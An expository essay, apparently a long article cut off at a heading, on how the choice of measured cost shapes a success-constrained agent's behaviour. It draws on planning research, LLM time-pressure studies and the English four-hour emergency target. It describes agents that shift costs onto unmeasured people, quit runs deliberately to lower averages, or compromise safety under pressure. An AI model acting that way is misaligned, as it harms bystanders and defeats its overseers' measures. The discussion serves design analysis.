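# Choosing and measuring the cost that a success-constrained agent minimizes

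## How a success floor and a cost together determine behaviour

A success-constrained agent must reach a goal with at least a stated probability, called its success floor, and picks the way of doing so that has the lowest cost. The agent's builder chooses what to count as the cost, which can be time, computation, energy, money, or distance from some trusted way of behaving. Planning theorists have studied such problems for decades, and engineers now set them for robots and for systems built from language models.

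Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, describe a typical case in which an automated warehouse vehicle has to reach a loading dock without hitting any workers. The operator sets the lowest acceptable probability of a safe arrival, and the vehicle meets it using as little battery as it can. Si, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents*, similarly describe a system that minimizes the fees for model calls subject to a reliability level that the user sets. The system answers questions with a small, cheap language model and a large, expensive one. In each of up to four rounds, a learned rule either accepts one model's answer or starts another round. On two sets of questions, the system cut total cost by up to 30 percent compared with other cost-aware methods.

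We set a success floor because an agent told to make success as likely as possible never has a reason to stop. *Superintelligence 12*, a summary of a chapter by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, describes an agent whose only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it has apparently made them, it still does better to use resources to become more certain that there are ten than to do nothing. With a floor of 0.99 on the probability of success, the agent gains nothing from certainty beyond 0.99, and any resources it uses to get more certainty count against it if the cost includes them. A cost that measures only a warehouse vehicle's battery use, for example, leaves out the time of a worker who stands aside to let the vehicle pass.

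### The formal problem

A policy is a rule that gives the agent's action, or the probabilities of its actions, in every situation. Dima, Fischer and colleagues (2024), in *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation*, let the rule depend on the agent's memory too: it takes the state of the world and the state of the memory, and returns a probability for each pair of an action and a new memory state. Write $\pi$ for the policy, $c(s,a)$ for the cost of taking action $a$ in state $s$, and $p$ for the success floor. The problem is then

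$$\min_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_t c(s_t,a_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad P_{\pi}(\text{success}) \ge p.$$

The expectation is an average over everything that chance can do along the way. For Pan and colleagues, success means entering a set of target states before entering any unsafe one, so a collision is a failure even if the vehicle reaches the dock afterwards. They also had to decide what the agent should do in a state from which no policy achieves $p$. There the cost drops out, and the agent raises its chance of success as far as it can. (A dead end, a state from which the goal can no longer be reached, is the extreme case.)

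The success floor divides policies into acceptable and unacceptable, and it usually leaves many acceptable ones. Dima and colleagues use this freedom in their method. Their agent tracks several quantities and must bring their expected totals into a permitted region, which they call an aspiration. A success floor fits this scheme because, if the agent scores 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise, its expected total is the success probability, which must lie between $p$ and 1. They want to use the remaining freedom to apply rules of thumb that favour cautious actions. A cost minimizer instead chooses among the acceptable policies by a single number, and if that number is a poor summary of what people care about, nothing else in the problem corrects it.

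*On Minimizing Total Discounted Cost in MDPs Subject to Reachability Constraints* (2021) studies a stricter version. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of a world that moves from state to state, partly by chance, in response to actions.) The agent must reach the target with the highest probability that any policy achieves, and cost only decides among the policies that do so. That may be right where failure is intolerable, but it means the agent will accept any increase in cost for even a tiny gain in reliability.

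Pan and colleagues varied $p$ for Safety Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot whose actions carry 10 percent random noise. With $p$ at 0, the robot learned to stand almost still, so it incurred almost no cost but hardly ever reached the goal. Between 0.1 and 0.7, it reached the goal at a high rate for a moderate extra cost. From 0.8 upwards, the cost rose steeply for marginal gains in success. The training method tends to push success above the floor set by $p$. With $p$ at 0.5, for example, the robot reached its goal about 94 percent of the time. In this experiment, $p$ therefore worked more like a setting for how strongly training favours success, and the steep rise from 0.8 does not show that cost climbs steeply once the robot succeeds 80 percent of the time.

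### The agent that makes the least effort

Writers on AI safety reached the same structure from a different starting point. A satisficer is an agent that looks for a good enough result instead of the best one. In *Defining a limited satisficer*, Stuart Armstrong (2015) objected that this leaves the agent underdefined, because many pathological ways of behaving also produce a good enough result. People who find satisficers reassuring imagine an agent that does "the minimum of effort to reach its goal" and disturbs the rest of the world no more than it has to. Armstrong's point was that a designer who wants these properties has to define them and build them in. He tried to define a proper satisficer by its effect on other agents. It should not be much help to an agent that maximizes the same goal, should not effectively resist one that minimizes it, and should make little difference to agents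 with other goals.

A reply under the post, apparently by a reader called Vaniver, summarizes the idea as "min n(x) s.t. u(x)>u_0". Here $x$ is a possible solution, $u(x)$ is how desirable it is, $u_0$ is the threshold for good enough, and $n(x)$ measures effort and negative externalities together. A negative externality is harm to people outside the decision that the decision-maker doesn't have to bear. The reply gives the example of keeping a room at the right level of light. Adjusting the curtains comes very early in the ordering by $n$, launching a satellite to block the sun comes much later, and a mission to destroy the sun comes so late that the agent will almost certainly never reach it. Replacing the threshold on desirability with a floor on the probability of success gives the formal problem above.

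The reply concedes that exact minimization gives up the computational simplicity that makes satisficers useful. The agent might instead check solutions in roughly ascending order of $n$ and take the first that is good enough. How well this works depends on how rough the order is.

The agent's behaviour in the curtains example depends mostly on $n$, and in particular on the decision to include harm to others in it. Another commenter pointed out that if $n$ leaves out harm, expecting a lazy agent to be harmless assumes that harming the world takes effort. If making ten paperclips and making ten paperclips while killing everyone take about the same effort, the agent may choose whichever its search finds first. Armstrong agreed, and gave this as his reason for penalizing such outcomes directly.

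Another objection in the same thread is that if an opponent made the goal hard to reach, an agent with a fixed threshold would use everything it has against that opponent, however modest the goal looked at the start. Armstrong answered that he wanted the threshold to depend on how easy the goal turns out to be. With a fixed success floor, minimizing cost makes the agent choose the lowest-cost acceptable policy, but doesn't limit how high that cost can be.

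### A delivery with four options

In this invented example, an agent has to deliver a parcel across a large building before a deadline, and it has four options. The last two columns concern a default policy, which is the baseline for measuring deviation. Here, the default policy is what couriers in the building have done up to now.

| Option | Success | Minutes | Kilojoules | Planning steps | Minutes of other people's time | Share under the default policy | Nats to commit to it |
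|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Hurry through a crowd | 0.96 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 0.06 | 2.81 |
| B. Take the first route found | 0.95 | 8 | 7 | 1 | 3 | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| C. Ask a colleague | 0.98 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 15 | 0.04 | 3.22 |
| D. Take the usual route | 0.97 | 7 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.22 |

Nats are the unit of KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. If the default policy takes option $x$ with probability $d(x)$ and the agent takes it with probability $q(x)$, the divergence is

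$$D_{KL}(q\,\|\,d)=\sum_x q(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{d(x)}.$$

For an agent that always takes the same option $x$, the cost reduces to $\ln(1/d(x))$. Always choosing the usual route has a cost of $\ln(1/0.80)$, or 0.22 nats, and always choosing the colleague has a cost of $\ln(1/0.04)$, or 3.22 nats. An option that the default policy never takes has infinite cost.

With a floor of 0.95, all four options are acceptable, and the agent's choice depends on which cost it minimizes. It chooses A to minimize time, C to minimize energy, B to minimize planning, and D to minimize deviation. An observer who saw only the behaviour of four such agents might think they had different characters (pushy, dependent, careless and conventional), but the task, the building and the floor are the same for all of them, and they differ only in the cost the designer put in the objective.

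Raising the floor to 0.97 rules out A and B. An agent that minimizes time, energy or planning now chooses C, and only one that minimizes deviation still chooses D. A stricter floor can therefore make the choice of cost matter less, because fewer options remain. It can also lead the agent to take more time from other people. The agent that minimizes time takes ten minutes from the people in the crowd at a floor of 0.95, and fifteen from a colleague at 0.97.

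Counting other people's minutes does change the agent's choice. If the designer adds them to the agent's own, one for one, the four options cost 12, 11, 20 and 8 minutes, and the agent chooses D at either floor. The designer has moved the accounting boundary, the line between the resources, people, periods and outcomes that are counted and those that are not. Counting one for one is itself a judgement. If a minute of other people's time counts for a tenth of the agent's own, the totals are 3, 8.3, 6.5 and 7.1, and at a floor of 0.95 the agent again chooses the option that puts it in the crowd.

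The agent need not commit to one option. If it tosses a coin between A and C, it succeeds with probability 0.97 and takes 3.5 minutes on average, compared with 5 minutes for C alone. *The Multi-Armed Bandit, with Constraints* (2012) states the general result, which it credits in part to earlier work by Eugene Feinberg and Uriel Rothblum. A decision problem with $W$ constraints on expected totals has an optimal solution that picks one policy at random at the start, from at most $W+1$ deterministic policies, and follows it throughout. With one success floor, the agent therefore needs at most two policies. *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (2011) gives a version without the random choice at the start. With one constraint, a fixed starting state and the same discount factor for the objective and the constraint, some optimal policy is deterministic in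 every state except at most one, where it chooses at random between two actions.

The coin toss may not be acceptable, because half the recipients get a delivery with a 0.96 chance of arriving, and only the average over the toss meets the floor. A designer who must give every recipient at least a 0.97 chance has to apply the floor to each outcome of the toss, and C is then again the fastest option that meets it.

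The toss also implies an exchange rate between time and reliability. Moving from A to C adds two percentage points of success and three minutes, or 1.5 minutes per point. An engineer who dropped the floor and instead gave the agent a bonus for each success, measured in minutes, would get A for any bonus below 150 minutes and C for any bonus above it. At exactly 150 the agent would have no preference, and no bonus would make it aim for 0.97. Pan and colleagues object, on related grounds, that such weighted objectives blur success and cost into one score and require someone to tune the weight by hand. With a floor, the designer sets the reliability, and the exchange rate follows from it.

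Minimizing deviation favours mixing even more. The default policy has a deviation of 0 nats and succeeds 96.8 percent of the time, so at a floor of 0.95 the agent leaves it unchanged. At a floor of 0.97 the default falls just short, and the agent makes the smallest change that meets the floor. The share of deliveries that go to the colleague rises from 4 to about 8.6 percent, the share that use the first route found drops from 10 to about 2.7 percent, and the share that use the usual route rises to about 86 percent. This policy deviates by 0.067 nats, less than a third of the deviation from always taking the usual route. But deviation only measures change from the default, so it leaves out the 2.3 minutes of other people's time that the default uses per delivery. An agent that copies the default exactly will keep using that time at a measured cost of zero.

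### Four decisions behind a recorded cost

The measured cost is the quantity that someone records and the agent minimizes. To turn a named cost such as "time" into a number, someone must first decide which runs and whose resources count, what period to cover, and whether to meter or estimate the figure.

The agent's average cost depends on which runs are counted. The formal problem counts all of them, including failures, so the agent can use the failures it is permitted to lower its average. Suppose that two in every hundred trips by the usual route meet a locked door and lose fifty minutes each before they succeed. With a floor of 0.95, the agent can give up at the door, which lowers its success rate from 0.97 to 0.95 and its average time from 7 minutes to 6. Averaging over successful runs alone is no better, because a failed run could then last all day without affecting the average. The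 success floor also depends on which runs are counted. Si and colleagues apply theirs only to questions that some sequence of their system's choices would answer correctly, and a question that neither model gets right in any round counts as meeting the condition. This is reasonable for judging the rule that chooses between the models, but a user who reads "90 percent reliable" as "right nine times in ten" will overestimate the system's accuracy.

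The third-to-last column in the table covers whose resources count, which is rarely a technical question. The courier's employer pays for the courier's minutes, but the people in the crowd may work for someone else.

The period over which costs are counted matters because costs can move in time as well as between people. A favour from a colleague today may mean a favour owed next week, and a record that ends at delivery will miss it. Many planning methods also discount later costs, as the 2021 paper on reachability constraints does. They multiply a cost at step $t$ by $\beta^{t-1}$, for some $\beta$ between 0 and 1. With $\beta$ at 0.9, a cost of 10 that the agent puts off by ten steps counts as about 3.5. Sometimes there is a good reason to treat later costs as smaller. Often the discount is used for mathematical convenience, and the agent then lowers its total by postponing burdens that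 will be just as large for people when they arrive.

A clock measures the minutes and a counter records the planning steps, but the kilojoules probably come from a model of the motors, and the minutes of other people's time almost certainly have to be estimated. An agent that picks the lowest of many cost estimates will tend to pick one that is too low, even if the estimates are right on average. Estimates of the success probability can be too optimistic for the same reason. Pan and colleagues use a corrected estimate of it in training and state that the estimate is not a certified bound. Si and colleagues set their final threshold on questions held back from training, which guards directly against an optimistic estimate.

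### Where a cost can go

An unmeasured cost is a real cost of the agent's behaviour that the record leaves out. Cost shifting means lowering the measured cost by raising an unmeasured one. In the delivery example, minimizing any of the three ordinary costs encourages cost shifting.

The agent that minimizes time creates an externality by shifting its cost onto people and things around it that have no part in the task. The crowd moves aside, which takes ten minutes of other people's time to save five minutes compared with the usual route.

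An agent that minimizes its own energy shifts the cost to a helper, which may be a tool, another AI system or a person. In the parcel example, the colleague does the walking. This may or may not be an externality, since a colleague who agreed to help, and whose time the employer pays for, is a party to the arrangement. Handing over the parcel may be sensible, but it is still cost shifting if the colleague's fifteen minutes aren't recorded anywhere, because then nobody can tell sensible handovers from wasteful ones.

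With planning as the cost, the agent can reduce it without shifting any burden outside itself. Taking the first route it finds saves two planning steps compared with the usual route, but uses an extra minute and two extra kilojoules of the agent's own energy, neither of which anyone measures. Pan and colleagues report a real example of substituting one resource for another. On a pendulum swing-up task, their method achieved a lower cumulative cost than a rival by following longer and smoother trajectories. That trade is worthwhile if delay is harmless, and the task's designers are the ones who know whether it is.

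The question-answering system of Si and colleagues can also leave a cost uncounted. To keep its reliability guarantee, it sometimes returns a set of several candidate answers, up to eight with four rounds, and somebody then has to work out which is right. The fees for model calls do not include that person's time. The objective can include a penalty on the size of the set, but Si and colleagues point out that the penalty can be set to zero because the number of rounds already limits the size.

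### Attributes left out of an objective

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) show precisely how bad outcomes can get when an agent maximizes an objective that leaves something out. In their model, a state of the world has $L$ attributes, and a person wants more of each. Resources are limited, so past some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot is given a proxy objective that includes only some of the attributes, and it maximizes that proxy.

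Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every unmentioned attribute ends at its lowest possible value. The proof is that if one were still above that value, the robot could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise a mentioned attribute, and score higher, so the process could not have settled there.

Ending at the minimum may be tolerable, but the second theorem gives two conditions under which it is not. The first is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is compact. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell loosely describe this as meaning that pushing the world too far in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The second is that some attribute the proxy omits can fall far enough. For any chosen level of utility, if the lower limit on that attribute is low enough, fully optimizing any continuous and strictly increasing proxy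 leaves utility at or below that level. Conversely, if compactness fails, this guarantee does not hold for some incomplete proxy. Compactness holds if, for example, utility and resource use each add up across attributes, every attribute always uses at least some minimum amount of resources per unit, and the benefit per unit of resources keeps shrinking towards zero as an attribute grows.

Their example is a system that recommends content and affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, and the sum of their squares may not exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. A proxy that adds up only revenue and engagement quality is highest when those two are about 7.1 and the others are zero, which gives a utility of about 14.

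Although these theorems are about a different agent, their exchange argument applies almost unchanged to an agent with a success floor. Minimizing a measured cost is the same as maximizing a proxy, the negative of that cost. The agent will use up something unmeasured whenever doing so lowers the measured cost and keeps success at or above the floor, as in Option A.

The theorems' guarantee of unlimited loss does not directly apply to this agent. They require a proxy that always increases with more of whatever it measures, but success beyond the floor is worth nothing to the agent, so it will not sacrifice anything to get more. Time, energy and deviation also cannot fall below zero. Once the agent reaches the lowest cost that the floor permits, it has no reason to reduce the cost further, and the damage depends on what it used up to get there.

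This limit on the savings is some comfort, but it doesn't limit the harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a worst-case robot that gains a tiny amount of a mentioned attribute while destroying an enormous amount of an unmentioned one. The best the person can do is switch it off at once. A cost minimizer can make equally lopsided trades. If only its own seconds count, it will hold up a hundred people for an hour when doing so saves it one second. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell rule such robots out by assuming the robot is "efficient", meaning that whatever it takes from unmentioned attributes goes entirely into mentioned ones. A success floor doesn't guarantee that an agent is efficient in this sense.

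Their two remedies also suit a cost minimizer. One is to hold the omitted attributes fixed, so that any gain on the proxy is a real gain. They concede that this is hard for a large and unknown set of attributes; impact penalties, which penalize an agent for changing the world, are attempts at it. The other is for people to keep revising the proxy so that it always includes the attributes that matter most per unit of resources. With an efficient robot, this guarantees improvement as long as those attributes matter clearly more than the rest, the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and it does not obstruct the revisions. For the delivery agent, a revision could be as small as adding the column for other people's minutes, though someone would first have to notice the crowd.

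## Fewest steps to a goal that may become unreachable

A step count is about the simplest cost a designer can choose. The standard planning model for this case is the stochastic shortest path problem, in which the agent minimizes the expected total cost of its actions (often 1 per action) until it reaches the goal. The model has a success floor of 1 and assumes that some policy meets it by reaching the goal with certainty from every state.

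Many tasks don't satisfy this assumption. A robot in a building can fall down a staircase, and a rover on Mars can get stuck for good. The robot is then in a dead end, and because it never arrives, its count of steps never stops. Suppose that a careful policy takes 20 steps when it succeeds and falls down the stairs once in a thousand runs. Its expected cost is

$$0.999\times 20+0.001\times\infty=\infty.$$

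A reckless policy that falls half the time also has an infinite expected cost. If every policy carries some risk of a fall, however small, they all have an infinite expected cost, and minimizing it gives the agent no reason to prefer the careful policy.

### What a dead end costs

*A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) divides these problems into three classes. In the mildest, dead ends exist, but the agent starts from a known state and can avoid them all. Minimizing expected steps still works, because any policy that risks a dead end has infinite cost and at least one safe policy has finite cost. Only the computation changes. Value iteration, a standard method that repeatedly re-estimates the cost of every state, never converges because its estimates for dead ends grow without limit. Methods that examine only the states on the current best plan can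 converge, because the estimated cost of a dead end soon grows high enough that the plan avoids it.

When the agent can't rule out a dead end, failure must carry a penalty, and in the next class of problems that penalty is finite. For example, a music fan remembers on the day of a concert that it is in another city. A business jet would almost certainly get the fan there. A regular airline is much cheaper, but the fan may miss the connection. Missing the concert would waste only the price of the ticket, so the regular flight is the rational choice.

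If the agent pays a penalty $D$ only when it enters a dead end, a state from which it can still reach the goal may have a higher expected cost than a dead end. Suppose a state's only action costs $\varepsilon(D+1)$ and leads to the goal with a small probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise to a dead end. The state's expected cost is $\varepsilon(D+1)+(1-\varepsilon)D=D+\varepsilon$, while a dead end costs $D$. A larger $D$ doesn't fix this. Kolobov and colleagues therefore cap the cost of every state at $D$. Once the expected cost of continuing reaches $D$, the agent pays $D$ and gives up. This is the same as adding to every state an action that costs $D$ and ends the task.

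The last class covers failures with an infinite price, such as a death on Mount Everest. Every policy then has an infinite expected cost again, so Kolobov and colleagues replace the single cost with two criteria in strict order. The agent first maximizes its probability of reaching the goal, as in the 2021 paper on reachability constraints. Among the policies that tie, it picks the one with the fewest expected steps in the runs that succeed. To find it, they build a copy of the problem without dead ends. If an action leads from state $s$ to state $s'$ with probability $T$, and $P^*$ is the best achievable probability of success from a state, the copy gives that move the probability

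$$T\cdot\frac{P^*(s')}{P^*(s)},$$

which is how often the move occurs among successful runs. Ordinary methods can then solve the copy.

A large enough finite penalty leads to the same policies as an infinite one. Below that threshold, the penalty controls reliability poorly. In one example, a risky action costs 1 and reaches the goal half the time, while a safe action costs 3 and always reaches it. If the penalty $D$ is 4, both actions have an expected cost of 3 ($1+0.5\times4$ for the risky one), so an optimal agent may fail half the time or never. A success floor of 0.9 would exclude the risky action whatever the penalty.

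Kolobov and colleagues compared finite and infinite penalties for unavoidable dead ends on 21 problems from planning competitions, 15 about driving and 6 about stacking blocks that can explode. On every problem, a penalty of 500 gave the same policy as an infinite penalty, and the solution was found at least ten times faster. The difference in speed was largest where the agent could avoid dead ends entirely, because the method for infinite penalties then has to search every reachable state to prove that success is certain. Raising the penalty to 500 million changed the solution time by a factor of at most 1.5, but only with shortcuts that recognized most dead ends early. Without them, solution times grew by orders of magnitude.

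These experiments are mainly about computing speed. The researchers chose the value 500 after inspecting each problem and know of no principled way to choose it, so the result is less useful to a designer who can't inspect the problem the same way.

### Two ways to count a failed run

A designer who accepts some failures has to decide how many steps a failed run contributes to the average. Teichteil-Königsbuch, in *Stochastic Safest and Shortest Path Problems*, counts only the runs that reach the goal, as Kolobov and colleagues do for infinite penalties. Trevizan, Teichteil-Königsbuch and Thiébaux (2017), in *Efficient Solutions for Stochastic Shortest Path Problems with Dead Ends*, include every run but stop counting a failed run's steps when the goal becomes unreachable.

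The two rules can rank the same policies in opposite orders. In this invented example, policies X and Y both succeed 90 percent of the time, and the step counts are averages.

| Policy | Steps in a successful run | Steps before the goal is lost | Average, successes only | Average, every run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 10 | 200 | 10 | 29 |
| Y | 12 | 2 | 12 | 11 |

The last column for X is $0.9\times10+0.1\times200=29$, and for Y it is $0.9\times12+0.1\times2=11$. An agent that counts only the steps in successful runs chooses X, which takes two fewer steps in each success but 200 steps in each failure. Those 200 steps may drain a battery or keep a customer waiting, but the agent doesn't count them. An agent that counts the steps in every run chooses Y. That seems the better choice here, but part of Y's advantage is that it fails quickly, and a quick failure can still be harmful, such as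 a fall down the stairs. Both rules also leave out whatever happens after the goal is lost, such as the work of collecting a broken robot.

Both Teichteil-Königsbuch and Trevizan et al. require the highest achievable probability of success before they compare steps. Otsubo (2024), in *Stochastic Shortest Path Problem with Failure Probability*, relaxes this to an upper limit on the probability of failure, which is equivalent to a minimum probability of success. Otsubo solves the problem with either counting rule.

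In the earlier delivery example, the courier used its permitted failures to give up at a locked door. Otsubo's mathematics allows the same move. Under the every-run rule, the agent may declare a run failed in any state from which it could avoid the goal forever. The count then stops, and reaching the goal afterwards adds a penalty. Under the successes-only rule, the agent has to remember how many steps it has taken, because a late success raises the average and a failure does not. In Otsubo's approximate method, an agent whose step count passes a large cut-off switches to a policy that minimizes its chance of reaching the goal. The cut-off keeps the calculation finite, and runs that long are rare. Still, a person waiting for the delivery would want the agent to keep trying to reach the goal.

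Otsubo tested the method on a simulated robot that crosses a square room with two obstacles. The robot steers every tenth of a second, with an error of up to 15 degrees either way, and any collision is a dead end. The robot made 100,000 trips under each policy. Otsubo also tried charges from 1 to 100 for each step after the robot hits the wall.

| Policy | Wall charge | Steps in a successful trip | Obstacle collisions | Wall collisions |
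|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewest failures, successes only | 1 | 19.34 | 9 | 0 |
| 5% ceiling, successes only | 1 | 16.10 | 2,735 | 279 |
| 5% ceiling, every run | 1 | 16.11 | 2,764 | 250 |
| 5% ceiling, successes only | 100 | 16.09 | 2,692 | 264 |
| 5% ceiling, every run | 100 | 16.28 | 3,083 | 0 |

With a 5 percent ceiling, the robot more often took the short way past an obstacle instead of a long detour. Successful trips became about 17 percent shorter, but collisions rose from 9 to about 3,000, so the robot saved roughly 105 steps for each extra collision. Otsubo calls the cautious policies too conservative, which is fair only if a collision is less bad than 105 extra steps. A collision that injures someone is worse than that.

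The higher wall charge had almost no effect on the robot that counted only successful runs, because its objective leaves out the cost of failures. The robot that counted every run stopped hitting the wall but hit the obstacles 319 more times than before, so its total number of collisions rose slightly, from 3,014 to 3,083. Within its failure allowance, it still failed about as often, but it shifted its failures from the wall to the obstacles, where the charge was lower.

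The robots failed on about 3 percent of trips, although the ceiling was 5 percent. Most of the gap comes from a safety margin in the method, which estimates the failure probability as if each step carried an extra 0.1 percent risk. Over 16 steps, this adds about 1.6 percentage points to the estimate.

A planner without such a margin may use up its whole allowance for failure, and then a small error in its model drops its success probability below the floor. *Resilient Strategies for Stochastic Systems* (Grover, Zubia and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing, among the policies that meet a floor, the one whose success probability takes the most disturbances to push below it. A disturbance could be a gust of wind that overrides a drone's chosen move. The drone may reach its target in calm air by flying close to some trees, but keeping its distance from them can let it survive a gust as well.

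### A charge for every step and no floor

Suppose now that the designer drops the floor, charges the agent for every step it takes, and adds a penalty $F$ for failing. If the agent can fail at once, doing so costs $1+F$. Policy Y costs 11 steps on average and fails a tenth of the time, so it costs $11+0.1F$. Trying is better only if

$$11+0.1F<1+F,\quad\text{that is, if } F>\frac{10}{0.9}\approx 11.1.$$

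With $F$ at 10, an agent that heads for the nearest dead end has a cost of 11, while one that tries to reach the goal with Y has a cost of 12. If X is the only available policy that tries to reach the goal, the penalty has to exceed about 31.1 to make trying less costly than failing immediately. A designer who assigns a cost to each step and ends the episode at failure without a penalty has set $F$ to zero, which makes immediate failure much less costly than either policy.

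In general, a policy that takes $n$ steps on average over all runs and succeeds with probability $p$ beats immediate failure only if $F>(n-1)/p$. This is a problem for agents that learn by trial and error, because they start out incompetent. A beginner that takes 100 steps and succeeds 5 percent of the time needs a penalty above 1,980 to make trying worthwhile, even if 12 would be enough for an expert. With a penalty of 100, the beginner could easily learn to quit before it learns to succeed.

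In a related case, the one-legged robot of Pan and colleagues stood almost still when its success floor was zero, although its cost depended on its actions rather than on time. Designers of walking robots often add a survival bonus, a reward for each moment without a fall, to make ending the episode less attractive. A success floor deals with the problem more directly, since an agent that must succeed 90 percent of the time can't choose immediate failure, no matter how much that would lower its cost.

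### Finishing by a deadline

The percentile version of the problem avoids averages. The designer picks a number of steps $\ell$ and a probability $\alpha$, and asks for a policy with

$$P_\pi(\text{steps to the goal}\le\ell)\ge\alpha.$$

A run that falls into a dead end misses the deadline, but it doesn't make the cost infinite. Success now means reaching the goal by the deadline, and $\alpha$ is the success floor.

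Randour, Raskin and Sankur (2014), in *Variations on the Stochastic Shortest Path Problem*, compare the versions using an employee's trip to work. The car is fastest on average, but heavy traffic makes one trip in ten last 71 minutes. The train takes 37 minutes door to door if it is on time. If it is late, each three-minute wait brings a train with probability 0.9. The bicycle always takes 45 minutes. Meggendorfer, in *Risk-Aware Stochastic Shortest Path*, suggests another criterion, conditional value-at-risk, which is the average over a chosen worst fraction of outcomes. The last column below shows it for the worst tenth.

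| Plan | Average minutes | Chance of arriving within 40 | Longest possible trip | Average of the worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 33 | at most 0.90 | 71 | 71 |
| Train, however long the wait | 37.3 | 0.99 | no limit | 40.3 |
| Train, but home to the bicycle after three delays | 37.3 | 0.99 | 58 | 40.5 |
| Bicycle | 45 | 0 | 45 | 45 |

An employee who wants the lowest average travel time will drive. One who wants a 95 percent chance of arriving within 40 minutes will take the train. One who cares only about the worst case will cycle. If the employee must never take more than an hour but otherwise wants a low average, the best plan is to try the train and fall back on the bicycle.

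The percentile criterion makes the employee in this example more cautious, but it can also make an agent take more risk. Suppose that ten minutes remain, the safe route takes eleven, and a short cut takes eight but leads to a dead end seven times out of ten. An agent that minimizes expected steps, with a large penalty for failure, takes the safe route and arrives a minute late. A percentile agent takes the short cut, because it treats arriving a minute late as no better than never arriving. With twelve minutes left, it would have taken the safe route. Once the deadline has passed, a percentile agent has no reason to finish at all. This is a familiar worry about waiting-time targets for hospital staff.

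The guarantee also depends on the probabilities in the model. On the day of a strike, the employee who waits for the train never gets to work. Randour and colleagues therefore consider a separate guarantee for each condition. The employee must arrive within 40 minutes without a strike, 50 with a strike, and 75 with both a strike and a road accident, each with a probability of 0.95. One policy satisfies all three guarantees, although the employee doesn't know in advance which condition holds. The employee waits at the station at most twice, then goes home for the car, and leaves the highway for a slower road after failing twice to make progress.

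A percentile agent must track the time it has used, whereas an agent that minimizes the average can act on its current state alone. The usual algorithm adds this time to every state and maximizes the chance of reaching the goal with the total at or below $\ell$.

### Language-model agents and the clock

Language-model agents don't seem to keep such a running total reliably. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (2026), two agents based on GPT-5.1 negotiated a hiring contract with a limit of 240, 300 or 360 seconds. In the control condition, both agents learned only the total time at the start. In the other condition, they also received the remaining time on every turn, and they closed more deals at all three limits, with about the same offer quality and dialogue length. If the agents could track time on their own, the updates should have made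 little difference. But the updates also remind agents that there is a deadline, so this comparison alone can't show whether the agents failed to track time or needed the reminder.

Agents that can see a clock may still not respond to time pressure. In *GPTNT* (2026), pairs of agents work together to defuse a simulated bomb during a countdown. They often misread the clock. Some wrote in their reasoning that they had to hurry, one with 50 seconds left, but their behaviour did not noticeably change afterwards. This observation comes from reading transcripts, so it is weaker evidence than the negotiation experiment.

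Urgent wording does shorten answers somewhat. *Discrete Minds in a Continuous World* (2025) compared normal and urgent versions of the same prompts on three sets of questions. With the urgent versions, average answer length fell by 10.6 percent on OpenbookQA (easy science questions), 8.4 percent on GSM8K (school mathematics) and 5.5 percent on GPQA (graduate-level science). The paper interprets the smaller cut on GPQA as a deliberate adjustment to the difficulty of the task, but the cut may equally be smaller because answers to hard questions contain less that can be trimmed. Nothing ran out in this experiment, so it measures a response to words about time.

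*Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with experiments of this kind. It gave seven models a questionnaire about choosing between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later, 30 times per model and condition, to measure how steeply each discounted the future. Pressure wording raised the discount rate 2.8-fold in a fresh conversation and 12.6-fold as a follow-up in the same conversation. A scenario that described strain without mentioning pressure raised it only 1.4-fold, and that effect vanished when responses that gave the same letter to every item were excluded. The paper concludes that much of the effect is a reaction to a conversational cue, since models treat a repeated question as a request for a different answer.

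*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes pressure that an experimenter writes into a prompt from pressure that builds up during a task as following the rules becomes slower, costlier or impossible. An agent with ten minutes left and a safe route that takes eleven is under the second kind of pressure, even if its prompt is calmly worded.

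## The four-hour target in English emergency departments

Since 2004, English hospitals have had to admit, transfer or discharge a set share of emergency patients within four hours of arrival. In the notation of the percentile problem, $\ell$ is 240 minutes, and $\alpha$ was 0.98 at first and later 0.95. A patient who leaves the department in time counts as a success, whether they go home well, go home too early or move to a ward.

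### The rule and its clock

In 2000 the government promised that by 2004 nobody would wait more than four hours in an emergency department. *Analysis of the distribution of time that patients spend in emergency departments* (Locker and Mason, 2005) describes how the government then allowed for some clinical exceptions and, from January 2005, required departments to meet the limit for 98 percent of patients. The government lowered this to 95 percent in November 2010.

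The clock starts when a patient first speaks to the receptionist or comes in from an ambulance. It stops when the patient leaves the department, so it covers examination and treatment as well as waiting. Time spent in an ambulance outside or on a ward doesn't count.

*Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2019) describes the incentives. Hospitals that reached the target early, between March 2004 and March 2005, received extra money for investment. Managers whose hospitals kept missing it were likely to lose their jobs. By 2011–12, a hospital that fell below 95 percent in any week was fined $300 for every patient who had stayed longer than four hours, when the average payment for an emergency patient was $140. A hospital with 1,000 patients in a week could therefore let 50 of them overrun without a fine, but a fifty-first would bring a fine of $15,300. The fine per patient was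 the same however long the overrun.

Hospitals responded by installing computer systems that track how long each patient has been in the department, and most hired staff to monitor those times. One medical student described patients' names lighting up on a whiteboard at three hours and managers appearing at three and a half.

### Departures just before four hours

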